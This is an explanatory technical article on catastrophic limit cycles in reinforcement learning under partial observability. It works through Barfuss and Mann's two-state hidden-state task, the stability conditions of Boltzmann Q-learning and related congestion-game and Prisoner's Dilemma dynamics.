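# Catastrophic limit cycles in multi-agent reinforcement learning under partial observability

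## What does it mean for learning agents to cycle?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this at once in a shared environment. Each agent typically has only part of the information that matters, a condition called partial observability. For example, a delivery robot's camera may cover one corridor but not the whole building.

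A learning agent may never settle on one way of behaving. Its behavior can keep changing, return to where it began, and repeat the same loop for as long as training continues. If learners that start nearby also end up in that loop, it is called a limit cycle, a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems. A limit cycle is catastrophic when the agent obtains about the worst possible reward. The phrase "catastrophic limit cycle" comes from Barfuss and Mann's *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning Dynamics with Irreducible Environmental Uncertainty* (2021). The cycle they showed involved a single learner, with no other agents, that could not tell which of two states it was in. In their one test with two competing agents, hiding the state made the learning more stable.

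### A game with hidden states

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, describes a small rescue problem that has nearly all the parts needed to define cycling. A victim is behind the left or the right door, with equal probability. The victim's location is the *state*, which the two rescuers, the agents, cannot see. Each agent receives a private *observation*, a signal of "left" or "right" that is correct with probability 0.8, and then takes an *action*, entering one of the doors. The agents share a *reward*: 10 if both enter the victim's door, −10 if both enter the empty one, and some penalty if they split up. A *policy* gives the probability of each action after each observation. Two examples are "enter the door that the signal indicates" and "always enter the left door".

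Observational noise, written ν, is the probability that an agent perceives the wrong one of two states. For the rescuers, ν is 0.2. At ν = 0.5, the signal would be right half the time and would carry no information.

Neither rescuer has a policy that is best regardless of what its partner does. Suppose the penalty for splitting up is −20. If one rescuer always enters the left door, the other does best by always entering left too, for an average reward of 0. Following its signal would average −7, because the pair would split up so often. If the first rescuer follows its signal instead, the second does best by following its own, for an average of −0.4, while always entering left would average −7.

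If the rescue repeats, with a new victim each time, an agent also has to weigh reward now against reward later. A reward k steps away counts γᵏ times as much as the same reward now, where the *discount factor* γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much. The rescuers' choices don't affect where the next victim will be, but in most environments of interest the agents' actions do affect how the state changes. The strength of this effect, called the coupling, matters a good deal for whether learning settles.

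A partially observable stochastic game puts these parts together. In the version that Barfuss and Mann use, it consists of:

- N agents and a set of states s;
- for each agent i, a set of actions and a set of observations;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that the state changes from s to s′ when the agents together take the joint action a;
- for each agent, an observation function Oⁱ(s, o), the probability that agent i receives observation o when the state is s;
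- for each agent, a reward function Rⁱ(s, a, s′).

All agents act simultaneously. Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in 1953, according to *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research*, a blog post by the research group UoE Agents. A common reference for the version with hidden states is *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2004). The definition also covers a single agent (N = 1) learning in a partly hidden environment, so the original catastrophic cycle fits in the same framework as the multi-agent cases.

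The definition doesn't specify how much of the past an agent may use, so a policy could depend on everything the agent has observed and done. Barfuss and Mann mostly study memoryless policies, which choose actions from the current observation alone. Their short workshop version, *Non-linear dynamics of multi-agent reinforcement learning in partially observable environments*, describes the agents as treating their observations as if they were the actual states. Memoryless policies take little computation to learn and run, and they are plausible for simple animals as well as simple programs. However, they respond the same way to different situations that look the same.

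An independent learner updates its own policy from its own observations and rewards, treating the other agents as part of the environment. Independent learning is the easiest way to apply single-agent methods to a group. Garrido-Merchán gives the exact condition under which it is sound: the agents see the state, and all but one keep their policies fixed. The remaining agent then faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem, and its best policy in that problem is a best response to the others' policies. Once the others learn too, the rewards and transition probabilities it faces shift during training, and the usual convergence guarantee for its method no longer holds. D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore advise against expecting simultaneous learners in general to converge to a fixed set of policies that are best responses to one another.

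### How the learning rule works

Q-learning is among the most studied methods in reinforcement learning, and it is the one behind the catastrophic cycle. The agent keeps a table of numbers Q(o, a), each an estimate of how much reward will follow from taking action a after observation o. In the textbook version the table has a row for every state. With hidden states, observations take their place. After each step the agent corrects one entry:

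Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α δ

δ = (1 − γ) r + γ max_b Q(o′, b) − Q(o, a)

Here r is the reward just received, o′ is the next observation, and max_b Q(o′, b) is the highest value in the table for any action b after o′. The temporal-difference error δ is the gap between the old estimate and a new one that combines the actual reward with the estimated value of what comes next. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of this gap that the agent closes in each update. The factor (1 − γ) keeps the table on the same scale as the rewards, so a constant reward of 10 forever has the value 10.

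Suppose a rescuer starts with a table of zeros, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. It gets the signal "left", enters the left door with its partner, and finds the victim. Then δ = 0.1 × 10 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the entry for entering left after a left signal rises from 0 to 0.1.

The table has to become behaviour, and an agent that always took the highest-rated action might never find out that another is better. The Boltzmann rule, also known as softmax, gives every action some chance:

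X(o, a) = exp[β Q(o, a)] / Σ_b exp[β Q(o, b)]

X(o, a) is the probability of action a after observation o, and the sum runs over all actions b. The intensity of choice β governs how strongly the agent favours the action it rates highest. For the rescuer, whose two entries now differ by 0.1, β = 4 gives a 60% chance of entering left after the next left signal. At β = 40 the chance is 98%, and at β = 400 the rescuer practically never tries the other door, so a high β means little exploration. Rewards enter δ with the factor (1 − γ), so changing the discount factor would also change how strongly rewards affect choices. Barfuss and Mann therefore often report β′ = β(1 − γ), which removes this side effect.

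These two rules combine into one. Adding αδ to a table entry multiplies its exponential by exp(αβδ), so the new probability of an action is its old probability times that factor, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1:

X_new(o, a) = X(o, a) exp[αβ δ̄(o, a)] / Σ_b X(o, b) exp[αβ δ̄(o, b)]

The bar over δ denotes an average. A real agent's errors are noisy because they depend on which states and rewards happened to come up. Barfuss and Mann replace these errors with their exact average under the agents' current policies, as if each agent collected an infinite batch of experience (all gathered under one unchanged policy) before every update. Equations of this kind are called deterministic learning dynamics because the current policies completely determine the next ones.

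Eliminating the table from the equations turns the old estimate Q(o, a) inside δ̄ into ln X(o, a)/β. The negative of this term becomes large when an action is very rare, which pushes the action's probability back up, but only weakly when β is high.

### Where a learning path can lead

With the learning rule in this form, a policy is a point and learning is a sequence of jumps between points. For one rescuer, the space of memoryless policies is a square. The horizontal axis is the probability of entering left after a left signal, and the vertical axis is the probability of entering left after a right signal. The lower right corner is the policy that follows the signal. The upper right corner is "always left", the lower left is "always right", and the centre is a coin toss. Along the diagonal from lower left to upper right, the agent ignores its signal. Two rescuers need four probabilities,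 so their joint policy moves in a four-dimensional cube.

A fixed point is a joint policy that the learning rule leaves unchanged. In the formula above, this happens when, after each observation, δ̄ is the same for every action with positive probability, because the factors then cancel. A fixed point is stable if learning that starts close to it stays close and returns to it. An unstable fixed point can exist even if no learner is ever found there.

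An artificial rule for updating a single probability p shows the difference. Each update multiplies the distance of p from 0.5 by a number m, with p kept between 0 and 1. If m is 0.5, a learner at 0.6 moves to 0.55, then to 0.525, and converges to 0.5, a stable fixed point. If m is −1.2, the learner overshoots, going from 0.6 to 0.38, then 0.644, then about 0.33, and reaching 0 on the ninth update. It then alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The value 0.5 is still a fixed point, but a learner that starts anywhere else ends up in this two-step cycle, the shortest kind of limit cycle. The example depends on jumps, because a quantity that moved smoothly along a line could not get past 0.5 without stopping there.

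Longer limit cycles pass through many policies, and in models with continuous time the loop is a closed curve. LaValle (2020), in *Limit cycles*, describes them as loops to which paths converge instead of converging to a point. *Constructive approach to limiting periodic orbits with exponential and power law dynamics* (2018) contrasts limit cycles with a conservative centre, a point surrounded by closed orbits that do not attract their neighbours. Learning in rock-paper-scissors can follow such orbits. Garrido-Merchán shows that in a standard continuous-time idealisation of learning, the product of the probabilities of rock, paper and scissors never changes, so a learner that starts at 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 circles the even mixture at a constant product of 0.035. A small push would move it permanently to a neighbouring orbit, whereas a learner pushed off a limit cycle returns to it. "Cycling"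 can mean either behaviour, and writers on multi-agent learning do not always say which they mean.

The remaining possibility is chaos, in which the policies keep moving within a bounded region without ever repeating exactly. Two learners with almost identical starting points drift apart until one no longer helps predict the other. If the gap doubles with each update, a difference of one part in a million grows to the size of the whole space in about twenty updates. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard test for chaos, which runs two copies of a system from nearly the same start and averages the logarithm of the factor by which the gap changes per step. A positive average indicates chaos, and a negative one means the copies come back together.

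### Cycles in the policy and cycles in behaviour

Agents can repeat a sequence of actions without their policies cycling. Two robots that take turns crossing a narrow bridge alternate their actions indefinitely, but their rule, "go if the other went last", never changes. They have finished learning, and the rule they learned may work very well.

Li and colleagues found loops of this harmless kind in trained neural networks with an internal memory. After the networks had learned to solve mazes and simple video games, the researchers stopped training and recorded the memory while the networks worked through unfamiliar tasks. Once a network had adapted to a task, its memory followed a closed loop and returned to that loop after being disturbed. The researchers suggest that these loops help make the behaviour robust. The loops are true limit cycles, but they occur in the state of the memory and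 the environment during use, while the policy stays fixed.

In the catastrophic kind of cycle, the policies themselves cycle over successive learning updates. Actions can also cycle under a fixed policy, and both kinds can occur in the same task. When Barfuss and Mann let their single learner remember its last action, it settled on a fixed policy of alternating between the two actions, which earned the highest possible reward.

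### What "catastrophic" refers to

Barfuss and Mann rarely use the phrase "catastrophic limit cycle", and in their discussion they define it only as one "within which the agent obtains the worst possible reward". They claim only that partial observability can produce such a cycle. Readers could easily assume that the cycle arose between agents, because the 2022 workshop version uses the phrase in the plural and has "multi-agent reinforcement learning" in its title.

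In catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics, "catastrophe" instead means a sudden jump in a system's long-run behaviour when some condition changes slightly. Casti gives the example of a national economy, in which an unseen shift of this kind might appear as an abrupt change in the growth rate. A catastrophe can even end a cycle. In *Analytical and Numerical Bifurcation Analysis of a Forest-Grassland Ecosystem Model* (2019), lowering one parameter from 6.5 to 3 moves the ecosystem from a regular oscillation to a steady state, which the paper calls a catastrophic shift. A catastrophic limit cycle in learning need not involve such a jump, because the policies may cycle regularly with the reward at the bottom of its range throughout.

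"Catastrophic" here refers to the agent's own reward, measured against the worst that its task allows. In the original demonstration, a toy problem, the worst was −1 per step. The word does not imply large-scale harm, as it does in discussions of catastrophic risk from AI. How much damage a real system would do in such a cycle depends on what the system controls and how well its reward reflects what people care about.

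## How can a hidden state trap a learner in its worst outcome?

The cycle that Barfuss and Mann called catastrophic needs only one agent, two states and two actions. The states are LEFT and RIGHT, and the actions, Left and Right, always take the agent to the state of the same name. The agent receives a reward of 1 for changing state and −1 for staying put.

| Current state | Action | Next state | Reward |
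|---|---|---|---|
| LEFT | Left | LEFT | −1 |
| LEFT | Right | RIGHT | +1 |
| RIGHT | Left | LEFT | +1 |
| RIGHT | Right | RIGHT | −1 |

An agent that sees the state can earn +1 at every step by always choosing the other side. An agent that always chooses the same side earns −1 at every step except perhaps the first, and no policy can average less than −1.

The task goes back to *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994), which used it to show how much a learner can lose by confusing two states. In that version, the payoffs are R and −R, and both states produce the same observation. An agent that sees the state collects R at every step, for a discounted total of R/(1 − γ). An agent that always takes the same action collects R once at best and −R from then on. The difference is 2γR/(1 − γ), which grows without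 limit as R grows. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the totals are 10 and −8. Choosing the action by coin toss at every step averages 0, which is better than either fixed action.

Memoryless learners can learn to choose each action half the time, which is the best memoryless policy. In *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, Williams and Singh ran the task with payoffs of 1 and −1, using an algorithm that changes the policy in very small increments. Their learner began by choosing one action 90% of the time and approached the even mix. The trap therefore depends on how the agent learns as well as on what it can observe.

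In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, Barfuss and Mann (2022) gave the agent a noisy sensor that reads "left" or "right" and is wrong with probability ν. The agent sees the true state when ν = 0, but at ν = 0.5 the reading gives it no information about the state, as in the 1994 task.

### From a policy to the next policy

The learning rule multiplies the probability of each action by exp[αβδ̄] and rescales, where δ̄ is the average temporal-difference error under the current policy. Barfuss, Donges and Kurths (2018), in *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games*, showed how to calculate δ̄ exactly for agents that see the state. They took the error over a batch of K steps and let K go to infinity. The share of the batch spent in each situation then equals that situation's probability, so sums over probabilities can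 replace sums over experience. They also replaced the agent's running estimates of future value with the true values under the current policy. The old estimate of the action's own value enters, as before, as −ln X/β.

An infinite batch is one interpretation of these equations, and the lecture notes *Learning dynamics* (Barfuss, 2024) give others. The agent may have an accurate model of its environment and calculate the averages from that. Or it may resemble an investor who splits a sum among the actions in proportion to the policy and sees what each part earns.

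A hidden state adds a difficulty because rewards depend on states, while the agent's choices depend on observations. Barfuss and Mann connect the two through a series of calculations. Suppose ν = 0.2 and the agent chooses Left with probability p₁ = 0.9 after observing "left" and p₂ = 0.6 after observing "right".

The chain starts with the *state policy*, the chance of each action in each true state. In LEFT the agent usually reads "left" but sometimes "right", so its chance of choosing Left is

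Y(LEFT) = (1 − ν)p₁ + νp₂ = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84.

In RIGHT the weights swap, and Y(RIGHT) = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66.

The state policy determines the *stationary distribution*, the share of time that the environment spends in each state if the policy stays fixed. Since choosing Left always leads to LEFT, the share P of time in LEFT must satisfy P = P × Y(LEFT) + (1 − P) × Y(RIGHT). Solving for P gives

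P = Y(RIGHT) / [1 − Y(LEFT) + Y(RIGHT)] = 0.66/0.82 ≈ 0.80.

Bayes's rule then gives the *implied belief*, the probability of each state given an observation. For the state LEFT it is

B(left) = (1 − ν)P / [(1 − ν)P + ν(1 − P)] ≈ 0.94

B(right) = νP / [νP + (1 − ν)(1 − P)] ≈ 0.51.

The sensor is correct 80% of the time, yet when it reads "right", the state is slightly more likely to be LEFT. The agent's policy keeps it in LEFT so often that false "right" readings are about as common as true ones. If the agent changed its policy, the same reading would mean something else. Singh and colleagues had already pointed out that the probabilities behind an observation depend on the policy.

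The implied belief B is the probability that the state is LEFT given an observation, although a memoryless agent never calculates it. Choosing Left earns −1 in LEFT and +1 in RIGHT, so its average reward after an observation is 1 − 2B. Choosing Right earns the opposite. After "left", Left averages −0.89 and Right +0.89. After "right", the two actions are almost equal, at −0.02 and +0.02. Weighting these averages by how often each observation and action occur together gives the policy an average reward of about −0.48 per step.

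The last factor is the value of what the agent observes next. An agent that chooses Left will be in LEFT and will probably observe "left", after which switching to Right yields a high reward. After "right", neither action yields much reward. This gives Left a small bonus in δ̄ (0.047 at γ = 0.9), whatever the agent has just observed.

The update is easiest to follow in log odds. The log odds of choosing Left are x = ln[p/(1 − p)], which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and −2.2 at 10%. Dividing the learning rule for Left by the one for Right removes the rescaling and leaves

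x_new = x + αβ[δ̄(Left) − δ̄(Right)].

With α = 0.01 and β = 400, the log odds after "left" fall from 2.20 to 1.65, so the chance of Left drops from 90% to 84%. After "right", the chance of Left rises from 60% to 64%. Together the two changes raise the average reward from about −0.48 to −0.38, although the second change alone would lower it slightly. The calculations then repeat from the new values.

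### With an uninformative sensor

Barfuss and Mann simulated the case ν = 0.5 but did not solve it by hand. The solution below follows from their equations.

Suppose first that the agent chooses Left with the same probability p after both observations. Its chance of choosing Left is then p in both states, and since Left always leads to LEFT, the environment is in LEFT with probability p. The observation does not change this, so the implied belief is also p. Left earns 1 − 2p on average and Right earns 2p − 1. The average reward of the policy is

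p(1 − 2p) + (1 − p)(2p − 1) = −(2p − 1)².

The agent's average reward is 0 when it chooses Left and Right equally often, and it falls toward −1 as the agent gets closer to always choosing the same action. The action it chooses more often earns less than the other. For example, when it chooses Left with probability p = 0.98, Left earns −0.96 and Right earns +0.96.

The next observation is a coin toss whichever action the agent takes, so the value of what comes next is the same for both actions and cancels. The difference between the two errors is therefore

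δ̄(Left) − δ̄(Right) = 2(1 − γ)(1 − 2p) − x/β.

Putting this into the update, writing β′ for β(1 − γ), and using the identity 2p − 1 = tanh(x/2) gives a rule with one variable:

x_new = (1 − α)x − 2αβ′ tanh(x/2).

The first term slowly pulls the policy back towards the even mix, and the second pushes it away from whichever action the agent currently favours. Both move the policy in the right direction, so only the size of the push can cause trouble.

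Near the even mix, tanh(x/2) is about x/2, and each update multiplies x by 1 − α − αβ′. If this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, the policy converges to the even mix. If it is below −1, the policy overshoots by more each time. The even mix is therefore stable only if

β′ < 2/α − 1.

Barfuss and Mann use α = 0.01, which puts the limit at 199. They ran the task below it, at β′ = 40, and above it, at β′ = 400.

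At β′ = 40, the multiplier is 0.59. An agent that starts by choosing Left 75% of the time moves to 67%, then 60%, then 56%, and continues towards 50%. At β′ = 400, the multiplier is −3.01. Even an agent that starts at 51%, almost at the best policy, moves to 47%, 59%, 25%, 95%, 1%, 97% and 2% in successive updates. It ends up alternating between about 98% Left and 98% Right, with an average reward of −0.92 under either policy.

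In the final cycle, each update turns x into −x, so the size of the swing satisfies (2 − α)x = 2αβ′ tanh(x/2). For β′ = 400, the solution is x ≈ 3.85. If a small disturbance moves the policy off this cycle, about 44% of the deviation remains after two updates, which complete one cycle, and about 20% remains after four. Nearby paths therefore converge to the cycle, making it a limit cycle.

| β′ (with α = 0.01) | Where learning ends | Average reward |
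|---|---|---|
| below 199 | even mix | 0 |
| 200 | 56% Left, then 44% | −0.01 |
| 250 | 86% Left, then 14% | −0.51 |
| 300 | 93% Left, then 7% | −0.74 |
| 400 | 98% Left, then 2% | −0.92 |
| 1000 | over 99.99% Left, then under 0.01% | −1.00 |

When the even mix loses stability, the swings start small and grow with β′, so the reward does not jump straight to its minimum. But raising β′ from 199 to 300 is enough to bring the reward three quarters of the way from zero to its minimum.

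The agent's ratings of the two actions hardly change throughout. At γ = 0.9, β′ = 400 means β = 4000, so log odds of 3.85 correspond to a difference of about 0.001 between the ratings, on a scale from −1 to 1. Each update shifts that difference by about 0.002, from slightly in favour of Left to slightly in favour of Right or the reverse. Because the intensity of choice is so high, even these tiny differences make the agent nearly certain to choose the higher-rated action.

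The agent's measurements are also accurate at every stage. While it mostly chooses Left, it is nearly always in LEFT, and Right earns +0.96 when the agent occasionally tries it. Once the agent mostly chooses Right, it is nearly always in RIGHT, and Right earns −0.96. An agent that could see the state would attribute the good results to being in LEFT, but the blind agent effectively has one row for both states, so it credits the action Right.

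The agent earns a single reward of +1 each time it switches sides. The model leaves out the steps on which the switch succeeds because a single reward has no weight in an infinite batch. These rewards would carry weight in a finite batch, which is one reason to ask whether the cycle persists outside the idealised equations.

### The same equation in road traffic

The one-variable rule also describes a problem in which nothing is hidden. *Unpredictable dynamics in congestion games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) studies a very large population choosing between two resources, such as roads that become slower as more people use them. Everyone observes the travel times on both roads and shifts towards the faster one. If they shift too strongly, the faster road becomes the slower one, and the population swings back.

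With two equally good roads, their equation is the one above, except that the share of drivers on the first road replaces p and the rate at which drivers discount past costs replaces α. The drivers' population-wide intensity of choice, a, equals 4αβ′. The stability limit for this case is a = 4(2 − α), which is again β′ = 2/α − 1. The blind agent crowds a state in the same way that the drivers crowd a road, but it does so alone, between one batch and the next.

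The correspondence is useful because Bielawski and colleagues proved results about all starting points. As long as the even split is stable, every starting share strictly between 0 and 1 converges to it. When the intensity of choice is high enough, all starting shares lead to a two-step cycle, except for a countable set that land exactly on the unstable even split. A blind learner with a high β′ therefore has practically no chance of starting from a share that avoids the cycle.

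The regular alternation depends on the symmetry of the task. Bielawski and colleagues describe asymmetry by b, the share of users on the first road that makes both roads equally good. For high enough intensities, they found a two-step cycle if b lies between (1 − α)/(2 − α) and 1/(2 − α), and chaos outside that range. At α = 0.01, the range runs only from 0.4975 to 0.5025. In the hidden-state task, changing the penalty for staying in LEFT from −1 to −1.05 would move the balance point outside this range, to b = 2/4.05 ≈ 0.494. A blind learner with slightly unequal rewards and a very high β′ could therefore behave chaotically instead of alternating regularly, but the theorem does not imply that this happens at β′ = 400.

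### Fast and slow directions

So far the agent has responded in the same way to both observations. In general it has two log odds, x₁ after "left" and x₂ after "right". When ν = 0.5, the push depends only on p, now the average of the two probabilities, and it is the same for both. Subtracting one update from the other removes the push altogether:

(x₂ − x₁)_new = (1 − α)(x₂ − x₁).

Near the even mix, the average of x₁ and x₂ still follows the earlier rule, but the difference between the agent's responses changes at a different speed. At β′ = 40, each update multiplies the agent's overall preference for Left or Right by 0.59 and the difference between its responses by 0.99. After ten updates, 0.5% of the overall preference remains, compared with 90% of the difference.

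In the square of memoryless policies, the fast direction runs along the diagonal from "always right" to "always left". The slow direction is perpendicular to it and leads to the corner where the agent chooses Right after reading "left" and Left after reading "right". With a reliable sensor, this corner is the best policy. Barfuss and Mann identified the two directions in their simulations and attributed their separation to partial observability. They observed that the agent with the low β′ moves along these directions, while the agent with the high β′ overshoots. At β′ = 400, the slow multiplier is still 0.99, but the fast one is −3.01.

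If the observation carries some information, the difference between the responses no longer just shrinks. Its update becomes

(x₂ − x₁)_new = (1 − α)(x₂ − x₁) + 4αβ′[B(left) − B(right)].

The new term is proportional to the difference between the two implied beliefs. When the agent spends half its time in each state, that difference is 1 − 2ν, which is 1 for a perfect sensor but only 0.02 at ν = 0.49. With so small a difference, the agent has very little to learn from, and the fast direction dominates early training.

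### The published runs

Barfuss and Mann have made the code for their results public, but most of the numbers for this task can also be checked by hand. They ran three noise levels with two values of β′, keeping α = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 throughout. When the responses to the two observations mirror each other and the policy has settled, the equations give an average reward of

(1 − 2ν) tanh[β′(1 − 2ν)].

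| ν | β′ | Updates needed in the simulation | Reward in the simulation | Reward from the equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | about 18 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 400 | 3 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 0.49 | 40 | about 600 | about 0.013 | 0.013 |
| 0.49 | 400 | at most 250 | about 0.02 | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 40 | about 580 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 400 | never settles | close to −1 | −0.92 |

The learning times also agree. With a perfect sensor, each early update moves the log odds toward the correct choice by about 2αβ′, which is 0.8 at β′ = 40 and 8 at β′ = 400. From even odds, one update of size 8 makes the agent choose correctly more than 99.9% of the time. Here, a high intensity of choice makes learning six times as fast without reducing reward.

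When an agent is blind or nearly blind at β′ = 40, the slow direction determines how long its policy takes to settle. Barfuss and Mann count a run as settled when an update changes the policy by less than 10⁻⁵. Suppose an agent with ν = 0.5 starts with a 34% chance of Left after one observation and 66% after the other. If each update multiplies the remaining distance by 0.99, the agent needs about 580 updates to settle. At ν = 0.49, an agent that starts from an even mix needs about 600. It ends up acting against its observation 83% of the time, which is worth only 0.013 per step because the observation is so unreliable.

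The run with ν = 0.49 and β′ = 400 is the most informative because the agent first swings as if it were blind and then escapes. During the swings, it chooses one action about 98% of the time. When that action is Left, the implied belief in LEFT is 98.0% after "left" and 97.8% after "right". The sensor's accuracy has not changed, but the agent's behaviour has made the two readings nearly equivalent. The difference between the agent's responses to them therefore grows by only about 0.03 per update at first.

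As the difference grows, the agent's overall choices become more balanced, and it spends more time in the less common state. This separates the two beliefs further and raises the growth rate to as much as 0.32 per update. Once the agent goes against its reading more than about 85% of the time, a shift in its overall preference changes its behaviour too little to cause overshooting, and the swings die out. The reward stays poor for many updates and then improves abruptly, as in the simulations.

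The paper relates the two intensities by β = β′/(1 − γ) in the main text but by β′ = β/(1 − γ) in a figure caption. Only the main text's version fits the results in these comparisons. Under the caption's version, a reported value of 400 would mean β = 40 and β(1 − γ) = 4, far below the limit of 199, so the blind agent would converge to the even mix. With a reported value of 40, the reward at ν = 0.49 would be about 0.0002 instead of 0.013.

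Barfuss and Mann conclude that as long as the observations carry some information, the agent with the higher β′ learns better policies faster. Their evidence for nearly blind agents comes from a single noise level, ν = 0.49, and the equations do not support the claim all the way to 0.5. At β′ = 400, the two beliefs stay too close together for the agent to escape the cycle if ν is above about 0.495. At ν = 0.498, an agent with β′ = 400 that starts near the even mix would keep swinging and earn about −0.92, while one with β′ = 40 would earn slightly more than 0. The cycle can persist only in a narrow range of noise levels at β′ = 400, but this range widens as β′ rises, because larger swings bring the two beliefs even closer together.

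## Does the cycle survive outside the idealised model?

The idealised model assumes that agents collect an infinite batch of experience before each update, which no real learner does. Barfuss and colleagues call this a separation of timescales. In the two-state task, the assumption removes the +1 reward for changing sides, the only reward that might have helped the blind agent. Barfuss and Mann acknowledge the problem and suggest that future work re-examine the task with timescales that are not fully separated.

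### How much the missing reward matters

Suppose an agent alternates between "always Left" and "always Right", changing every K steps. The first step after each change earns +1 and the other K − 1 steps earn −1, so the average reward per step is

[1 − (K − 1)]/K = −1 + 2/K.

| Steps between changes (K) | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.8 |
| 128 | −0.98 |
| 1,024 | −0.998 |
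| infinite | −1 |

At K = 1 the agent changes sides on every step and earns the highest possible reward. The same flipping earns less when the agent learns more slowly. At K = 2 the agent does no better than a coin toss, and by K = 10 its reward is close to the minimum. In the cycle at β′ = 400, the policies are 98% Left and 2% Left instead of pure, which multiplies each of these rewards by 0.92.

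Flipping on every step beats any fixed memoryless policy, the best of which earns 0. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) deliberately uses this kind of advantage for single agents with hidden states. Its algorithm learns policies that repeat on a fixed schedule, because these can outperform policies that never change. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) gives further examples in which changing the policy over time helps. But a longer schedule is not always better. In the two-state task, a schedule of period 2 earns +1, while one of period 3 has to repeat an action at least once per round and earns at most 1/3.

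Ordinary Q-learning, which updates after every step, would not find the period-2 schedule by itself. For example, an agent that receives the same observation in both states, with a Q-table of zeros and the settings of the catastrophic run (α = 0.01, γ = 0.9, β′ = 400), might start in RIGHT, choose Left and earn +1. This raises its Q-value for Left by only 0.001, but the intensity of choice is so high that the probability of Left rises from 50% to 98%. The agent is now in LEFT, where it will probably choose Left again and earn −1. The value at K = 1 is therefore what perfect flipping would earn, not a forecast for Q-learning.

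### Would a learner with finite batches keep swinging?

Barfuss and Mann did compare their equations with an algorithm that learns from sampled experience. The agent's sensor was wrong 40% of the time, β′ was 40, and the agent started by choosing Left 30% of the time after either observation. They averaged 25 runs with batches of 128 steps and 5 runs with batches of 1,024. The sampled policies followed the predicted path well, and the equations took about a hundredth of the computing time. (The caption gives γ as 0.09, although the other runs of this task use 0.9.)

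This comparison shows that the averages are a good approximation where learning converges, but it does not test the cycle. At β′ = 40, below the stability limit of 199, even a blind agent converges, and the agent here has some information about the state.

The update rule gives a rough estimate of how finite batches would affect the cycle at β′ = 400. For an agent with a single observation, the +1 at each switch makes the current action look slightly better than it is, which multiplies the push towards the other action by 1 − 2/K. At K = 128 the push is 1.6% weaker, as if β′ were 394 instead of 400. That is still far above the limit, so the missing reward alone would not stop the cycle.

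Sampling noise disturbs the cycle more, because the agent rarely tries the action that would do better. While it chooses Left 98% of the time, a batch of 1,024 steps contains about 21 trials of Right. Chance variation in those trials would typically shift the log odds by about 0.25. Each update swings the log odds by 7.7, and the policy tends to return to the cycle after a disturbance, so the alternation should continue.

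A batch of 128 steps contains fewer than three trials of Right on average, and about 7% of batches contain none. After a batch with no trials of Right, the agent lowers its rating of Left but has no new evidence about Right. The log odds then move only about half as far as usual, which brings the policy close to the even mix. The swings build up again over the next few updates. With batches of 128, the agent would therefore spend most of its time near the minimum reward, with occasional short recoveries. Barfuss and Mann show no sampled runs at β′ = 400, so a simulation would still have to confirm these estimates.

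With batches of 10, about 80% of batches would contain no trial of the rarer action. The deterministic equations assume that the agent revises its ratings of both actions after every batch, so they no longer describe a learner with batches this small, even approximately.

### When the agent updates only the action it took

Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, examine the opposite extreme, a learner that updates after every step. They call this original form of Q-learning incremental. They report that the batch equations match sampled learners with batches of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 steps, but not those with smaller batches.

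Their test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 5 and the other receives 0. The game has a single state, so nothing about the environment is hidden, and the agents do not remember earlier rounds.

Incremental Q-learning revises only the rating of the action just taken. In expectation, each rating therefore changes in proportion to how often the agent chooses that action:

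Q(a) ← Q(a) + α X(a) [r̄(a) + γ max_b Q(b) − Q(a)]

Here r̄(a) is the average reward for action a against the other agent's current policy. The batch equations lack the factor X(a), so the rating of an action taken 1% of the time adjusts to new conditions as fast as that of an action taken 99% of the time. With the factor included, the policies alone no longer determine what happens next, because two agents with the same policy can have different ratings and will then learn differently.

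Both models have the same fixed point, at which each agent cooperates about 23% of the time (with an intensity of choice of 1). The batch equations converge to it within a few hundred updates, whatever the discount factor. Goll and colleagues simulated incremental learners with α = 0.01 and γ = 0.8, which behaved differently. In one run, the agents started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and appeared to settle on mutual cooperation, which lasted about two million steps. They then behaved differently from each other for a time before beginning an oscillation that did not end. In another run, which started near even odds, the oscillation began after about 70,000 steps.

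The long quiet phases come from out-of-date ratings. While both agents cooperate, each one's rating of cooperation climbs towards 15, the discounted value of receiving 3 forever. They almost never defect, so their ratings of defection stay near the low starting values. Defecting would bring a higher reward, but the agents take a very long time to discover this. Goll and colleagues call such a phase metastable, meaning that it looks like an equilibrium but eventually ends. Anyone who stopped the run after a million steps could conclude that the agents had learned to cooperate. A slow drift in the ratings can reveal that learning has not finished, so it helps to check them as well as the policies.

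The oscillation has a related cause. Suppose agent 2 has been defecting almost all the time, and its rarely updated rating of cooperation catches up. Agent 2 starts to cooperate more, which raises what agent 1 can earn from either action. Agent 1 defects more often than it cooperates, so its rating of defection rises first, and it nearly stops cooperating. Agent 2 now earns less, and its rating of defection falls quickly, which makes it cooperate even more. Once agent 1's rating of cooperation has caught up, the roles reverse.

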